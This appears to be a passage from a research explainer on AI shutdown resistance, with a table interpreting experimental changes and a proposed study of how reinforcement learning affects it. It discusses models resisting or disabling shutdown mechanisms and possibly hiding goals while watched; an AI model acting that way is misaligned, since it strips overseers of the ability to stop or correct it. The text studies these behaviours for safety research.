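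| Change to the setup | If resistance stops | If resistance continues |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that shutdown takes priority over the task | The original instructions may have been ambiguous | Confusion about priorities is a less likely cause |
| Announce the shutdown after the task is complete | The model was probably protecting the task | A habit or a longer-lasting goal is more likely |
| Promise that another copy will finish the task | The model cared about the result, not its own part in it | The model may want to do the task itself, or may be acting on habit |
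| Replace the switch with an unfamiliar kind of shutdown | The model may have been reacting to a familiar obstacle | It may understand what shutdown would cost |

A model that complies when told that shutdown takes priority may have following instructions as its overall goal, or it may have a goal of its own that it can't pursue while someone is watching. Giving a clear instruction is still a useful way to test whether developers can control the behaviour, which matters in practice whatever the cause.

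To measure how reinforcement learning affects shutdown behaviour, researchers would need to train some copies of one base model to complete tasks for automated rewards and others to satisfy human raters. They would then give all the copies the same prompts and compare those of similar ability. Otherwise, a model trained for automated rewards might resist shutdown more often only because it was better at noticing and disabling the shutdown mechanism. Both groups' training data would also need to contain equally many examples of agents accepting shutdown, since even a few could teach one group a response that the other never learned.
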